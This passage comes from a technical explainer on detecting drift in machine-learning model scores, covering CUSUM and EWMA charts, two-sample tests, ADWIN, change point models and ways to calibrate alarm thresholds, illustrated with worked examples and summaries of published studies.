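Dividing by $\delta$ gives the earlier rule with $k = \delta/2$. This is why textbooks and lecture notes, such as Bourazas (2026), *Statistical Process Control*, recommend an allowance of half the shift the user most wants to detect.

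A badly chosen allowance can delay detection by months. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, simulated a daily performance measure whose mean dropped by 0.6 standard deviations. With $h = 4$ and $k = 0.6$, the average delay was 26.5 days. With $k = 1$ it was 184 days, because the allowance exceeded the shift, so the sum still tended to fall after the change and reached the limit only through a chance run of low values. The larger allowance also raised the average time between false alarms from about 400 days to about 8,200. The usual advice would be $k = 0.3$, half the shift. By Siegmund's approximation, $k = 0.3$ with $h = 6.9$ would have about the same average time between false alarms as $k = 0.6$ with $h = 4$ and cut the delay from 27 days to 21.

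The scores don't have to be normally distributed. The lender could count an application as "low" if its confidence is below 0.65, which usually happens 5% of the time, and watch for a rise to 8%. Each low score then adds $\log(0.08/0.05) = 0.47$ to the sum, and each other score subtracts $\log(0.95/0.92) = 0.032$. The right sum also depends on the kind of change the user expects. If drift doubles the standard deviation of normally distributed scores without moving their mean, the log-likelihood ratio is $0.375z^2 - 0.69$, so the chart should add up squared deviations. A CUSUM for the mean is poorly suited to this change because high and low scores cancel in each of its sums.

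### Why the delay depends on the logarithm of the ARL

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio per score after the change:

$$D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0) = \int f_1(x)\,\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx.$$

$D$ is zero only if the two distributions are the same. After the change, the CUSUM statistic increases by $D$ per observation on average, so it takes about $b/D$ observations to rise from zero to a threshold $b$.

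The threshold itself depends on the false alarms. While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$ of each score has an expected value of exactly 1. The product of these ratios from any given starting time therefore also has an expected value of 1, and a standard inequality says that such a product ever reaches $e^b$ with probability at most $e^{-b}$. At most about one starting time in $e^b$ leads to a false alarm, so the ARL is at least about $e^b$. Hence a threshold of $b = \log(\mathrm{ARL})$ is high enough, and

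$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log(\mathrm{ARL})}{D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)}.$$

Xie and colleagues also give Tze Leung Lai's matching lower bound, which shows that no method can do much better when false alarms are rare.

For a normal mean shift, $D = \delta^2/2$. With $\delta = 1$ and an ARL of 465, the formula gives $6.14/0.5 \approx 12.3$ observations, more than the 10.4 in the published tables. The estimate is too high because the inequality gives only a loose lower bound on the ARL. For a single sum at $h = 5$, the bound is $e^5 \approx 148$, while the actual ARL is above 900.

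Raising the ARL tenfold adds only $2.3/D$ observations to the delay, while halving a mean shift quadruples the delay. For the lender, a rise in the share of low scores from 5% to 8% gives $D \approx 0.008$, so at an ARL of 10,000 applications, detecting it would take roughly 1,140 applications, or about three days.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Gary Lorden measured delay as the average delay for the worst possible change point and the worst possible data before it. For CUSUM, this average is longest when the sum is at zero as the change occurs. Lorden proved that as the permitted false alarm rate goes to zero, no method has an appreciably smaller worst-case delay than CUSUM. George Moustakides later showed that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure at every false alarm rate.

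Both results assume that the scores are independent, that they all follow $f_0$ before an abrupt change and $f_1$ after it, and that the user knows both distributions. Uncertainty scores can violate each of these assumptions.

When applications arrive in clusters, or confidence varies with the day of the week, successive scores are dependent. Runs of high scores are then more common than in the independent data used to calculate the tables, and CUSUM adds up those runs. Gradual drift has no single post-change distribution $f_1$. Even when the change is abrupt, $k$ is right for only one size of shift, and the lender can't know in advance how far the scores will move.

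The user also has only an estimate of $f_0$, taken from the calibration set. If the estimated baseline mean is off by 0.25 standard deviations, unchanged data appear shifted by that amount, and the ARL falls from 469 to 140 according to the run-length table. An error of this size is typical when the lender estimates its baseline from only 16 daily means.

The standard ARL figures also assume normal data, while confidences can't exceed 1 and often cluster near that limit. Prathapan and colleagues compared a normal stream with the daily AUC of a simulated classifier, an accuracy measure that requires knowing the correct answers. Both streams had the same mean and standard deviation. With $k = 0.6$ and $h = 5$, false alarms came every 1,251 days on average for the normal stream and every 474 for the AUC. With $k = 1$ and $h = 4$, the figures were about 8,200 and 1,040. The AUC did slightly better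 at one of the four settings they tested. Detection delays differed far less, so a monitor like this could detect test shifts about as quickly as expected and still raise several times as many false alarms as planned.

Charting daily means instead of single scores brings the data closer to a normal distribution. Conover and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy, which replaces each score with its rank among earlier scores and converts the rank into a normal value. Neither remedy removes the dependence between scores. Anyone setting $h$ for a real deployment has to allow for all of these problems.

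The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is a close relative of CUSUM. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting times, where CUSUM keeps only the largest:

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,e^{\ell(x_t)}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

Its threshold is easy to set, because a threshold of $A$ guarantees an ARL of at least $A$ when $f_0$ and $f_1$ are correct. On the lender's ten days of entropy, with $\delta = 1$, the statistic is about 294 on day 9 and about 1,200 on day 10. With a threshold of 465, it would raise the alarm on day 10, the same day as CUSUM. When false alarms are rare, its delay follows the same formula as CUSUM's.

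### A test on radiographs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) compares a three-sigma chart with CUSUM on simulated streams of medical images. In the simulation, a clinic sends 100 images a day to a model meant for chest X-rays. Each image's out-of-distribution score is the cosine similarity between its features and the average features of the training images, and the charts track the daily mean score for 60 days. For the first 30 days, between 0% and 1% of each day's images are something other than chest X-rays, such as CT scans or X-rays of bones. From day 31, the share is between 2% and 4%, so the average number of wrong images rises from about one every two days to three a day.

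The three-sigma chart did not clearly signal a change. From day 31, the daily means stayed below the baseline and came close to the lower limit without crossing it. CUSUM, with $k = 0.5$, raised the alarm with a one-day delay.

The exact delay is uncertain. A table in the same preprint gives two days for $k = 0.5$ and one day for $k = 0.1$. The journal version, by Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, reports an alarm on day 31 itself. In both versions, CUSUM signalled sooner than the three-sigma chart. It was also faster on a stream of CT slices in which the share from the wrong angle rose to between 3% and 5%. There CUSUM took two days, while the three-sigma chart first signalled on day 37 in the preprint and on day 34 in the journal version.

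The comparison may have put the three-sigma chart at an unfair disadvantage. Both versions describe limits based on the standard deviation of the training images. If that is the standard deviation across single images, the limits were far too wide for daily means, because the mean of 100 independent images has a standard deviation only a tenth as large.

The test is also weak evidence about false alarms. The preprint's table lists none before day 31, but with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$, which the researchers call a common limit, Siegmund's approximation gives an ARL of about 170 days. That ARL is rather poor, yet a chart with it would still run for 30 days without a false alarm more than 80% of the time. When the researchers mixed X-rays of children into a stream of adult ones, CUSUM raised several alarms before the simulated change. They suggest that X-rays of older children look much like those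 of adults.

### More elaborate averages

Many papers propose more complicated versions of the EWMA, such as the double EWMA, which takes the EWMA of an EWMA. Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* that such charts add complexity without improving detection.

One objection to the double EWMA is that it can give older scores more weight than newer ones, which a monitor meant to detect recent changes should not do. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a score that is $j$ steps old has weight $0.01\,(j+1)\,0.9^j$. This weight peaks at eight or nine steps, where it is nearly four times that of the current score.

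Poor weights can go unnoticed because many studies assume that the shift is present from the first observation, when there are no old scores to dilute it. In real monitoring, a change usually comes after a long normal period. Even the plain EWMA is mildly affected by old scores. If it is well below zero when the scores shift upwards, it must first rise back to zero, whereas CUSUM's upper sum never falls below zero.

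Other studies compare a new chart with a weak competitor. The generally weighted moving average, the subject of at least 66 papers, needs an average of 129 observations to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. The ordinary EWMA in the original comparison, with $\lambda = 0.25$, needs 170. But Knoth and colleagues show that an EWMA with $\lambda = 0.152$ needs only 128 at the same ARL of 500. For a shift of one standard deviation, this EWMA needs 8.9 observations and the generally weighted chart needs 11.7. The generally weighted chart also has to store all past data, because it has no recursive formula. It did slightly better, but only for shifts of two to three standard deviations or more that came late in the stream.

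Knoth and colleagues found the same pattern for charts that feed an EWMA into a CUSUM. An ordinary CUSUM with a suitably smaller $k$ detects changes about as fast as the combined chart at the start of monitoring, and faster later on. They also correct several published variances and run lengths. In one case, the simulation code was missing a statement, so the run lengths printed for a two-sided chart were those of a one-sided chart.

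## How do detectors compare recent scores with earlier ones?

CUSUM and EWMA charts of a score reduce the baseline to a mean and a standard deviation. The lender could instead keep a set of earlier scores and compare it with a set of recent ones. Suppose five earlier confidences are 0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.94, and five recent ones are 0.80, 0.86, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.98. Both sets average 0.91, so a chart of the mean would show no change, although the recent scores are far more spread out.

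Several two-sample tests can make this comparison. The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov** test compares the share of each set at or below each value and takes the largest gap. Here the largest gap is 0.6, at a value of 0.94, because all five earlier scores but only two of the five recent ones are at or below it. The **Cramér–von Mises** test uses the gaps at all ten scores. It adds their squares, which come to 1.00, and scales the total for the sample sizes, which gives 0.25. The **Mann–Whitney** test pairs every recent score with every earlier one and counts how often the recent score is higher. That happens in 15 of the 25 pairs, close to the half expected by chance. This test detects whether one set tends to have higher scores, so it misses most changes in spread.

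Five scores per set are too few for any of these tests to be conclusive. If sets of 20 showed the same pattern, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises tests would detect a change at the 5% level, but the Mann–Whitney test would not.

These tests also suit scores that don't follow a normal distribution. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) notes that if nothing has changed, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic behaves the same way for every continuous distribution. The same limits therefore work for confidences that cluster near 1, although many identical scores, such as confidences rounded to 1.00, break the continuity assumption. The paper tests each new sample against a baseline sample and tracks the p-values with an EWMA, so earlier samples also affect the comparison.

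### A fixed baseline or two moving windows

The simplest design compares a window of recent scores with a fixed baseline. In *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021) applied it to classifier confidence, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test or a t-test. They trained each model without one of its classes, mixed that class into the later data, and looked for the smallest share that set off the alarm in at least half of their simulations. For a neural network classifying handwritten digits, this share averaged about 1%. A less accurate logistic regression on the same digits needed 4%, perhaps because its confidences were noisier to begin with. Random forests that graded loans needed 1% to 3%. But for an image classifier trained without cars, no share of cars set off the alarm.

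*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* reports similar results for safety classifiers. The monitor detected 87% of the shifts, taking about 40 inputs on average with a window of 100 scores. The alarm could come before new scores filled half the window because the shifts were large, with mostly harmful prompts replacing harmless ones. This design depends heavily on its baseline. False alarms became 5.4 times as frequent when the monitored traffic was more varied than the calibration traffic.

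The test's threshold must also suit the window size. Singh tested the population stability index with a fixed threshold of 0.2. It raised constant false alarms on small batches, but these faded once a day's batch held more than about 200 records. In the same simulations, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose threshold rises as the batch shrinks, raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30, on average, at every batch size.

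A monitor can compare two adjacent windows that both move along the stream, instead of using a fixed baseline. One detector that Ackerman and colleagues tested uses a Mann–Whitney test to compare the last 20 values with the 20 before them. KSWIN, which raised many false alarms in Farran's tests, is a variant that compares the newest scores in its window with a random sample of the older ones.

A detector that compares adjacent windows adapts to a lasting benign change, whereas one with a fixed baseline keeps producing alarms until someone replaces the baseline. But comparing adjacent windows can detect a change only while it lies between them or inside one of them. Once both windows have moved past the change, their scores match again, even if the model is still performing poorly. The comparison can also miss slow drift, because the scores barely change from one window to the next.

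### How large must a window be?

Suppose a classifier's confidences have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.15$, slightly more than the lender's, and its owner wants to detect a fall of $\delta = 0.02$ in their mean. The monitor compares two windows of $n$ independent scores each. The difference between the window means has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, and the alarm goes off when the difference exceeds three standard errors. To cross that limit 90% of the time, the true fall must be $3 + 1.28 = 4.28$ standard errors. Therefore

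$$n = \frac{2\,(3+1.28)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 18.3 \times 0.0225}{0.0004} \approx 2{,}060.$$

At the lender's 400 applications a day, each window would cover more than five days. A fixed baseline allows a smaller recent window, which needs only about 1,030 scores if the calibration set is so large that its mean is practically exact, and about 1,150 with a calibration set of 10,000.

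The best window size depends on the size of the change, which the user rarely knows in advance. Detecting a fall of 0.01 would require about 8,250 scores per window, while a fall of 0.10 requires only 83. A larger window would still detect the larger fall, but more slowly, because old scores dilute the new ones. After a fall of 0.10, the average difference reaches the limit in about 290 inputs with windows of 2,060, compared with about 58 inputs with windows of 83. However, windows of 83 are too small to detect a fall of 0.02 reliably.

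### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses the window size from the data. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that the user does not have to guess how fast the data will change. It accepts any numbers between 0 and 1. Most applications feed it the model's errors, though some detectors give it the model's uncertainty instead. For each new value, it does the following:

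1. Add the value to the window, which now holds $n$ values.
2. Split the window into an older part with $n_0$ values and a newer part with $n_1$, and compute the two means $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat\mu_1$. Repeat this for the other possible splits.
3. If the means differ by more than a limit $\varepsilon$ at any split, report a change and drop the oldest values until no split exceeds its limit.
4. Otherwise keep everything, so that the window grows while the data are stable.

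The cut rule is

$$|\hat\mu_0 - \hat\mu_1| > \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the user's tolerance for false alarms, not the size of a fall as before. The rule comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the mean of independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value, whatever their distribution. The factor $n$ inside the logarithm corrects for testing many splits at once. The value $m$ is half the harmonic mean of the two lengths, although *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) calls it the harmonic mean, as is common. Using the full harmonic mean would make the limit about 30% too small.

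Suppose ADWIN's window holds 1,000 confidences that average 0.91, and the mean of new scores then falls to 0.61. With the common setting $\delta = 0.002$, ADWIN reports the change after about 90 new scores. It then drops the old scores, so 0.61 becomes the new baseline. If the lender overlooks the alarm, ADWIN will not repeat it, whereas a monitor with a fixed baseline would keep signalling.

Small changes are much harder for ADWIN. For a fall of 0.02, the average difference reaches the limit only when each part of the window holds about 47,700 scores, which would take the lender four months per part. Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the most variable data possible between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A second version of the rule uses the variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the values in the window:

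$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{m}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}} + \frac{2}{3m}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.15, this version needs about 5,600 scores in each part, still well above 2,060, partly because it guards against false alarms at every split.

ADWIN guarantees that, at each step, the chance of a false alarm is at most $\delta$ if the mean has not changed within the window. At $\delta = 0.002$, this allows up to one false alarm every 500 observations on average, but the bound is so conservative that Farran found far fewer.

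The same caution makes ADWIN miss changes. *What Changed?* (2026) compared detectors on streams of prediction errors. With default settings, ADWIN had a false alarm rate of 0.18, missed 60% of the changes in a synthetic benchmark called SEA, and took between 56 and 5,320 observations to detect the rest. DDM, which raises an alarm when the error rate rises, missed only 5% and took at most 660 observations, but its false alarm rate was 0.65.

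*When to Retrain* (2026) also ran ADWIN on prediction errors and found that $\delta = 0.002$ gave no false alarms during calibration, while $\delta = 0.001$ occasionally missed an abrupt change. In a window of 500, halving $\delta$ raises the Hoeffding limit by only about 2.5%, so those changes must have been barely detectable at either setting.

Both versions of ADWIN's rule compare means, so neither would detect a difference between the five earlier and five recent confidences in the first example, however many times the pattern repeated.

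### Change point models

A change point model also searches over splits, but it can use any two-sample test. In 2012, Ross and Adams built two such models, one using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the other the Cramér–von Mises test, to detect arbitrary changes in a distribution when the original distribution is unknown.

The method starts once it has a minimum number of scores, often 20. At each later time $t$, it divides the history after every score $k$, tests the scores before the split against those after it, and keeps the largest result:

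$$D_t = \max_{1<k<t} \left| \frac{\tilde D_{k,t} - \mu_{k,t}}{\sigma_{k,t}} \right|.$$

$\tilde D_{k,t}$ is the raw test statistic, and $\mu_{k,t}$ and $\sigma_{k,t}$ are its mean and standard deviation when nothing has changed. Without this standardisation, some split positions would produce larger values than others regardless of any change. The detector raises an alarm if $D_t$ exceeds a critical value $h_t$, and uses the best split as the estimated change point.

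A detector that can choose where to split the scores can separate those from before and after a change more cleanly than one that uses fixed-length windows. If the change happened eight scores ago, a recent window of 20 mixes twelve scores from before the change with eight from after it, while the best split separates them. In an illustration by Ackerman and colleagues, the Cramér–von Mises statistic is 16.67 at a wrong split and 53.44 at the right one.

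At the thousandth score there are almost a thousand splits to compare, and the largest of so many results can be high by chance, so the critical values rise with time. In *Parametric and Nonparametric Sequential Change Detection in R*, Ross (2015) chooses them to keep the conditional false alarm rate at a constant $\alpha$, for an ARL of $1/\alpha$. No formula gives them in general, so he finds them by simulating unchanged streams and stores them in a table. His software has tables for ARLs from 370 to 50,000.

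In one of his simulations, the share of ones in a stream of zeros and ones rises from 0.4 to 0.6 after 100 observations. Raising the ARL from 500 to 1,000 increases the average delay in detecting this change from 43 to 61 observations, but reduces the share of runs with a false alarm before the change from 15% to 8%.

A change point model is easy to deploy because it uses the early part of the stream as its baseline and needs no calibration set. However, it cannot detect anything that went wrong before monitoring began, and it performs poorly while its history is short. Ross simulated normal data whose standard deviation rose by half while the mean did not change. A model built on the Mood test, which looks for changes in spread, took an average of 94 observations to detect the change when it came after 50 observations, and 28 when it came after 300. These averages come from 100 runs each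 and vary widely, but the longer history clearly helped.

A detector can also average the statistic over all splits instead of taking the largest value. Erlemann, Lockhart and Yao (2020) studied this approach for sequences of fixed length in *Cramér-von Mises tests for Change Points*. The average kept some power against changes that shrink as the sequence grows, and they present evidence that the maximum does not. However, the average does not directly estimate when the change happened, because it does not identify a particular split.

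Retesting the whole history after every score also takes a lot of computing. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) describes NP-FOCuS, a related method that needs less computing. It tracks the shares of scores below several chosen thresholds and discards split points that can no longer matter.

### The IBM experiments on handwritten digits

Ackerman and colleagues at IBM applied change point models to the confidence of digit classifiers. They ran their unseen-digit experiment, in which the missing digit appears only in the second half of each stream, on a logistic regression. They left out eight of the ten digits, one at a time, and built 50 streams for each combination of missing digit and one of eight patterns of change. One change point model used a t-test, which looks for a change in the mean, and another used the Cramér–von Mises test. For comparison, the researchers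 also ran a t-test after every batch of 20 scores, without correcting for repeated testing.

The Cramér–von Mises model raised a false alarm on close to the target of 5% of the streams. The t-test model did so on about 10%, probably because its critical values assume normally distributed data, and confidences are not normally distributed. The ordinary t-tests had far higher rates. One of them, which tried every split between batches, almost always raised an alarm before the unseen digit appeared.

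The researchers describe the 5% target as the chance of a false alarm at each new score. That would mean an ARL of 20, and practically every stream would have a false alarm among its 1,000 normal scores. If the target is instead the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the normal half of the stream, the ARL would be about 20,000.

Both change point models detected most of the changes before the stream ended. Gradual changes took longest to detect, but small abrupt changes could also be slow. When the digit suddenly made up a quarter of the images and stayed at that level, some streams ended without an alarm. The models also missed some changes in which the digit made up half of the images for 15 batches and then disappeared.

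The researchers then used the estimated change point to look for the cause. They picked up to ten later images whose confidences were unusual compared with those before the change. In many scenarios, at least 60% of these images on average showed the unseen digit, so a person reviewing them would probably spot the problem.

In their 2021 study, Ackerman and colleagues ran a related test with a classifier trained without images of the digit 0. The new images were small photographs of animals and vehicles. Each batch held 20 images, and the number of new ones rose by one with each batch until they filled it. The table shows the results of 300 runs.

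| Method | Alarm before the change | Estimated change point too early |
|---|---|---|
| Change point model, t-test | 15.7% | 24.7% |
| Change point model, Lepage | 1.7% | 9.7% |
| Change point model, Cramér–von Mises | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| Ordinary t-tests, every split | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary t-tests, first batch against each later one | 58% | 58% |

The last column is higher for the change point models because it also counts alarms that came after the change but for which the estimated time of the change was too early. The Lepage test, which responds to changes in both level and spread, and the Cramér–von Mises test also detected the photographs sooner than the t-test. The researchers suggest that the photographs changed the distribution of confidences without shifting its mean much.

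Some results of the two IBM experiments are inconsistent. The photographs cannot explain why Cramér–von Mises had so few false alarms here, since false alarms happen before the photographs appear. The classifier or the settings must have differed. The ordinary t-tests over every split almost always raised a false alarm in the experiment with the unseen digit, but here they raised none and detected the change extremely late. Repeated uncorrected tests at the 5% level should produce many false alarms, so the zero in the table probably reflects a different procedure or a mistake.

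## How is the alarm threshold chosen?

The choice usually starts from the number of false alarms that the monitor's owner will accept. *Sequential detection of a temporary change in multivariate time series* (Watson, Septier and colleagues, 2021) recommends deciding which average run length (ARL) is tolerable, setting the threshold to match, and then checking the resulting detection delay.

Suppose a service scores 1,000 inputs a day and its owner will accept one false alarm a year, which means an ARL of 365,000. For a CUSUM of log-likelihood ratios, the ARL is at least $e^h$, so a threshold of $h = \log 365{,}000 \approx 12.8$ is high enough. If the scores are normally distributed and their mean shifts by half a standard deviation, the sum grows by an average of 0.125 per input. The delay is then about $12.8/0.125 \approx 102$ inputs, or two and a half hours.

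| Budget | ARL | $h$ | Delay, shift of 0.5 SD | Delay, shift of 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 30,400 | 10.3 | 83 | 2,060 |
| One a year | 365,000 | 12.8 | 102 | 2,560 |
| One in ten years | 3,650,000 | 15.1 | 121 | 3,020 |

An owner who accepts a false alarm every month instead of every year detects the larger shift only 20 inputs (about half an hour) sooner and the smaller shift half a day sooner.

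These thresholds are higher than they need to be, because $e^h$ is only a lower bound on the average number of inputs between false alarms. By Siegmund's approximation, the CUSUM with $h = 12.8$ would average about 5.2 million inputs, or 14 years, between false alarms. A threshold of 10.1 is enough to limit false alarms to one a year, and it cuts the detection delay from about 99 inputs to 78.

An owner with several monitors has to divide the false alarm budget among them. If ten monitors share one false alarm a year, each needs an ARL of 3.65 million. Singh tested the equivalent for repeated tests, a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. He concludes that it made the detectors less sensitive and substantially reduced false alarms, but his detailed tables list the same false alarm counts with and without the correction.

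### Simulating the threshold

Formulas like these need a known distribution. An owner who has only a calibration set can resample it instead. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) sets a CUSUM threshold this way:

1. Draw blocks of consecutive scores at random from the calibration set and join them into an artificial stream of $N$ scores.
2. Run the CUSUM along the stream and record its highest value.
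3. Repeat this many times.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that keeps the share of streams with an alarm within the budget $\alpha$.

If no threshold meets the budget, the procedure rejects the whole configuration.

Simulating the service's false alarms directly would take streams several years long, but shorter streams are enough because CUSUM run lengths are roughly exponential. At an ARL of 365,000, about $1-e^{-10{,}000/365{,}000} \approx 2.7\%$ of streams with 10,000 scores should have an alarm. The owner can therefore simulate 5,000 such streams and pick the threshold that about 135 of them cross. Chance variation in that count makes the ARL uncertain by about 9%.

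The length of the simulated streams matters if the budget covers a fixed period. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) calibrated a cutoff for p-values on 1,000 simulated unchanged data sets and found that longer monitoring periods needed stricter cutoffs. The length of the baseline period made little difference, probably because each simulated data set had its own baseline period, so the cutoff already allowed for a poorly estimated baseline.

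*gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that simulates thresholds for either an ARL or a lifetime false alarm probability. A constant threshold is often enough for an ARL, but limiting the lifetime false alarm probability typically requires a threshold that keeps rising. For the paper's test of a change in the mean, this threshold grows in proportion to $\log t + \sqrt{\log t}$, so it rises by about 84% between the thousandth and the millionth observation. Of the other packages compared in the paper, only one could set a threshold for a chosen ARL.

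Calibration should use only unchanged data, because a threshold tuned on simulated drift might not suit other kinds of drift. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses only unchanged streams to pick the most sensitive threshold whose alarm rate stays within the false-alarm budget.

*CURA* (2026) gives an example of how much a stricter budget reduces detection. It runs a CUSUM on uncertainty signals from AI agents that operate a computer, and its budget limits the share of successful runs that set off an alarm.

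| Budget | Threshold | Successful runs with an alarm | Failed runs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.7 | 2.4% | 28% |
| 10% | 17.0 | 6.6% | 42% |
| 20% | 5.5 | 15.9% | 61% |

The false alarm rates are below the budgets because the method leaves a margin to keep the true rate within budget with 95% confidence. They may also slightly understate the true rates, since they were measured on the same successful runs used to set the thresholds.

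Resampling works less well for a Shewhart chart, which reacts to single extreme scores. At an ARL of 365,000, only one score in 365,000 exceeds its threshold, and a calibration set of 10,000 scores contains almost no information about scores that extreme. For these charts, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) therefore mainly suggest simulating from a fitted distribution in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*. A CUSUM depends less on the extremes because it adds up many moderate deviations.

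### Thresholds that hold the false alarm rate constant

With a constant threshold, a detector that compares a moving window of $W$ scores with a fixed reference is most prone to false alarms soon after its first window fills, because later windows contain scores that have already passed earlier tests. Cobb and colleagues hold the false alarm rate at a chosen level $\alpha$ by setting a separate threshold $h_t$ for each early step, such that

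$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(S_t > h_t \mid S_{t-1} \le h_{t-1}, \ldots, S_W \le h_W) = \alpha,$$

where $S_t$ is the measured distance between the window and the reference. They find the thresholds from $N$ calibration scores:

1. Set aside $2W-1$ scores at random as a short artificial stream, and use the rest as the reference. Repeat this many thousands of times.
2. For the first full window, find the threshold that a share $\alpha$ of the streams exceed.
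3. Discard those streams, move the window along by one score, and find the threshold that a share $\alpha$ of the remaining streams exceed.
4. Continue to the end of the streams, and keep the last threshold from then on.

The last threshold can stay in place because, by then, the window no longer contains any scores from the first window, and every later window has a similar history of passed tests. The stream and the reference should also share no scores, because overlap would make them look too similar and the thresholds would come out too low.

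In simulations with 1,000 calibration scores, a window of 25 and target average run lengths (ARLs) from 128 to 1,024, two earlier methods missed their targets by 19% to 25% on average, while the new method missed by 1.0% to 1.4%. One of the earlier methods, the B-statistic, ran about 30% above its target in one setting and about 30% below in another, so no constant correction would have fixed it. The other, LSDD-Inc, originally had ARLs orders of magnitude above the target, and the researchers had to modify it to finish the comparison. At equal ARLs, the new thresholds detected changes at least about as fast as the old ones.

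The method needs many artificial streams because it estimates a very rare event directly. The researchers used 100,000 streams for an ARL of 5,000, and at the same ratio, an ARL of 365,000 would need about 7 million. The method also shuffles the calibration scores, which removes any dependence between neighbouring scores, so its thresholds are reliable only if real scores are independent of each other.

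### What goes wrong with real scores

Real scores often depart from the assumptions used to set a threshold, and at a high ARL even small departures matter. In standardised units, the service's CUSUM has $k = 0.25$ and a threshold of 20.3, set to give one false alarm a year. The next table gives its approximate ARL when it monitors for a rise in the score and one assumption fails at a time.

| Problem | Approximate ARL | Time between false alarms |
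|---|---|---|
| None | 365,000 | 1 year |
| Baseline from 1,000 scores, one standard error too low | 123,000 | 4 months |
| Baseline from 100 scores, one standard error too low | 14,000 | 2 weeks |
| Correlation of 0.2 between successive scores | 15,000 | 2 weeks |
| Scores 0.35 SD higher at night | 1,000 | 1 day |
| Strongly skewed scores | 37,000 | 5 weeks |

A baseline estimated from few data is off by one standard error or more in the harmful direction in about one calibration set in six. For the chart with 1,000 calibration scores, an error of one standard error in the other direction would give an average run length (ARL) of about 1.1 million and make the chart slower to detect changes. The owner can't tell which direction the error in their baseline takes.

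Gandy and Kvaløy measured this effect for a CUSUM with a target ARL of 100. With a baseline from 50 normal observations, only about half of the charts reached the target, and more than 20% had an ARL below 50. When they estimated only the mean, the effect was still substantial with 1,000 observations. Adjusting the threshold until the ARL averaged over all calibration sets is 100 makes the problem slightly worse. A few charts with very long run lengths raise that average, so the adjustment lowers the threshold and gives more charts short run lengths.

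They fix this by guaranteeing the target for 90% of calibration sets. They draw new sets of the same size from the calibration set and estimate a baseline from each. For each baseline, they compare the threshold calculated from the new set with the threshold needed to reach the target on data from the original set. They then raise the original set's threshold by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of cases. In simulations, 90% of the adjusted charts reached the target, with only slightly longer delays. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) recommends the same form of guarantee, which specifies a minimum ARL and the share of calibration sets that may fall short of it.

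The simplest remedy is to collect more calibration data. With 10,000 scores, the service's ARL would still be about 258,000 even if the baseline were one standard error too low.

**Dependent scores.** Even a correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring scores increases the variance of long sums by half. To get back to one false alarm a year, the service would need to raise its threshold by nearly half, which would increase the delay by a similar proportion.

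Block resampling finds such a threshold from the data by drawing blocks of consecutive scores, which preserves runs of high scores. Resampling one score at a time would break up these runs and make the threshold too low. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) uses block resampling because its data have no known distribution or correlation pattern. It adjusts the CUSUM limit on the resampled data until the chart reaches its target ARL.

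Another option is to predict each score from the previous ones and chart the prediction errors. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) does this with an autoregression, which predicts each value from a weighted sum of recent ones. Xie and colleagues describe a version for likelihood ratios that replaces each density with the density given all earlier observations. Under certain conditions, a threshold of $\log(\mathrm{ARL})$ is then still high enough. Both approaches need a good model of the dependence. When *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) fitted a simple model to simulated data with a complicated correlation pattern, the prediction errors were still correlated, so the limits were wrong. Block resampling with blocks of 50 gave better limits, and longer blocks improved them further.

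The service could also chart batch means. With a correlation of 0.2 that fades quickly, the means of successive batches of 50 scores are almost independent. The owner should measure their standard deviation from actual batches, because dividing the standard deviation of single scores by $\sqrt{50}$ would give a value about 18% too small. A shift of half a standard deviation in the scores is nearly three standard deviations of a batch mean, so the chart would detect the shift in two or three batches.

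Daily and seasonal cycles in the scores can set off the alarm. Suppose a third of the service's inputs arrive at night, and their scores average 0.35 standard deviations above the overall mean. After subtracting the allowance of 0.25, the CUSUM gains about 0.10 per input, or 33 over a night. The threshold is 20.3, so the alarm goes off on most nights.

Block resampling is a poor remedy here. The blocks would include the nightly climb, and the threshold would rise until it covered the climb, which would delay the detection of real changes. It is better to remove the cycle first. The owner can estimate the usual score for each hour and weekday, subtract it, and chart what remains. Gandy and Kvaløy use such a CUSUM for regression models:

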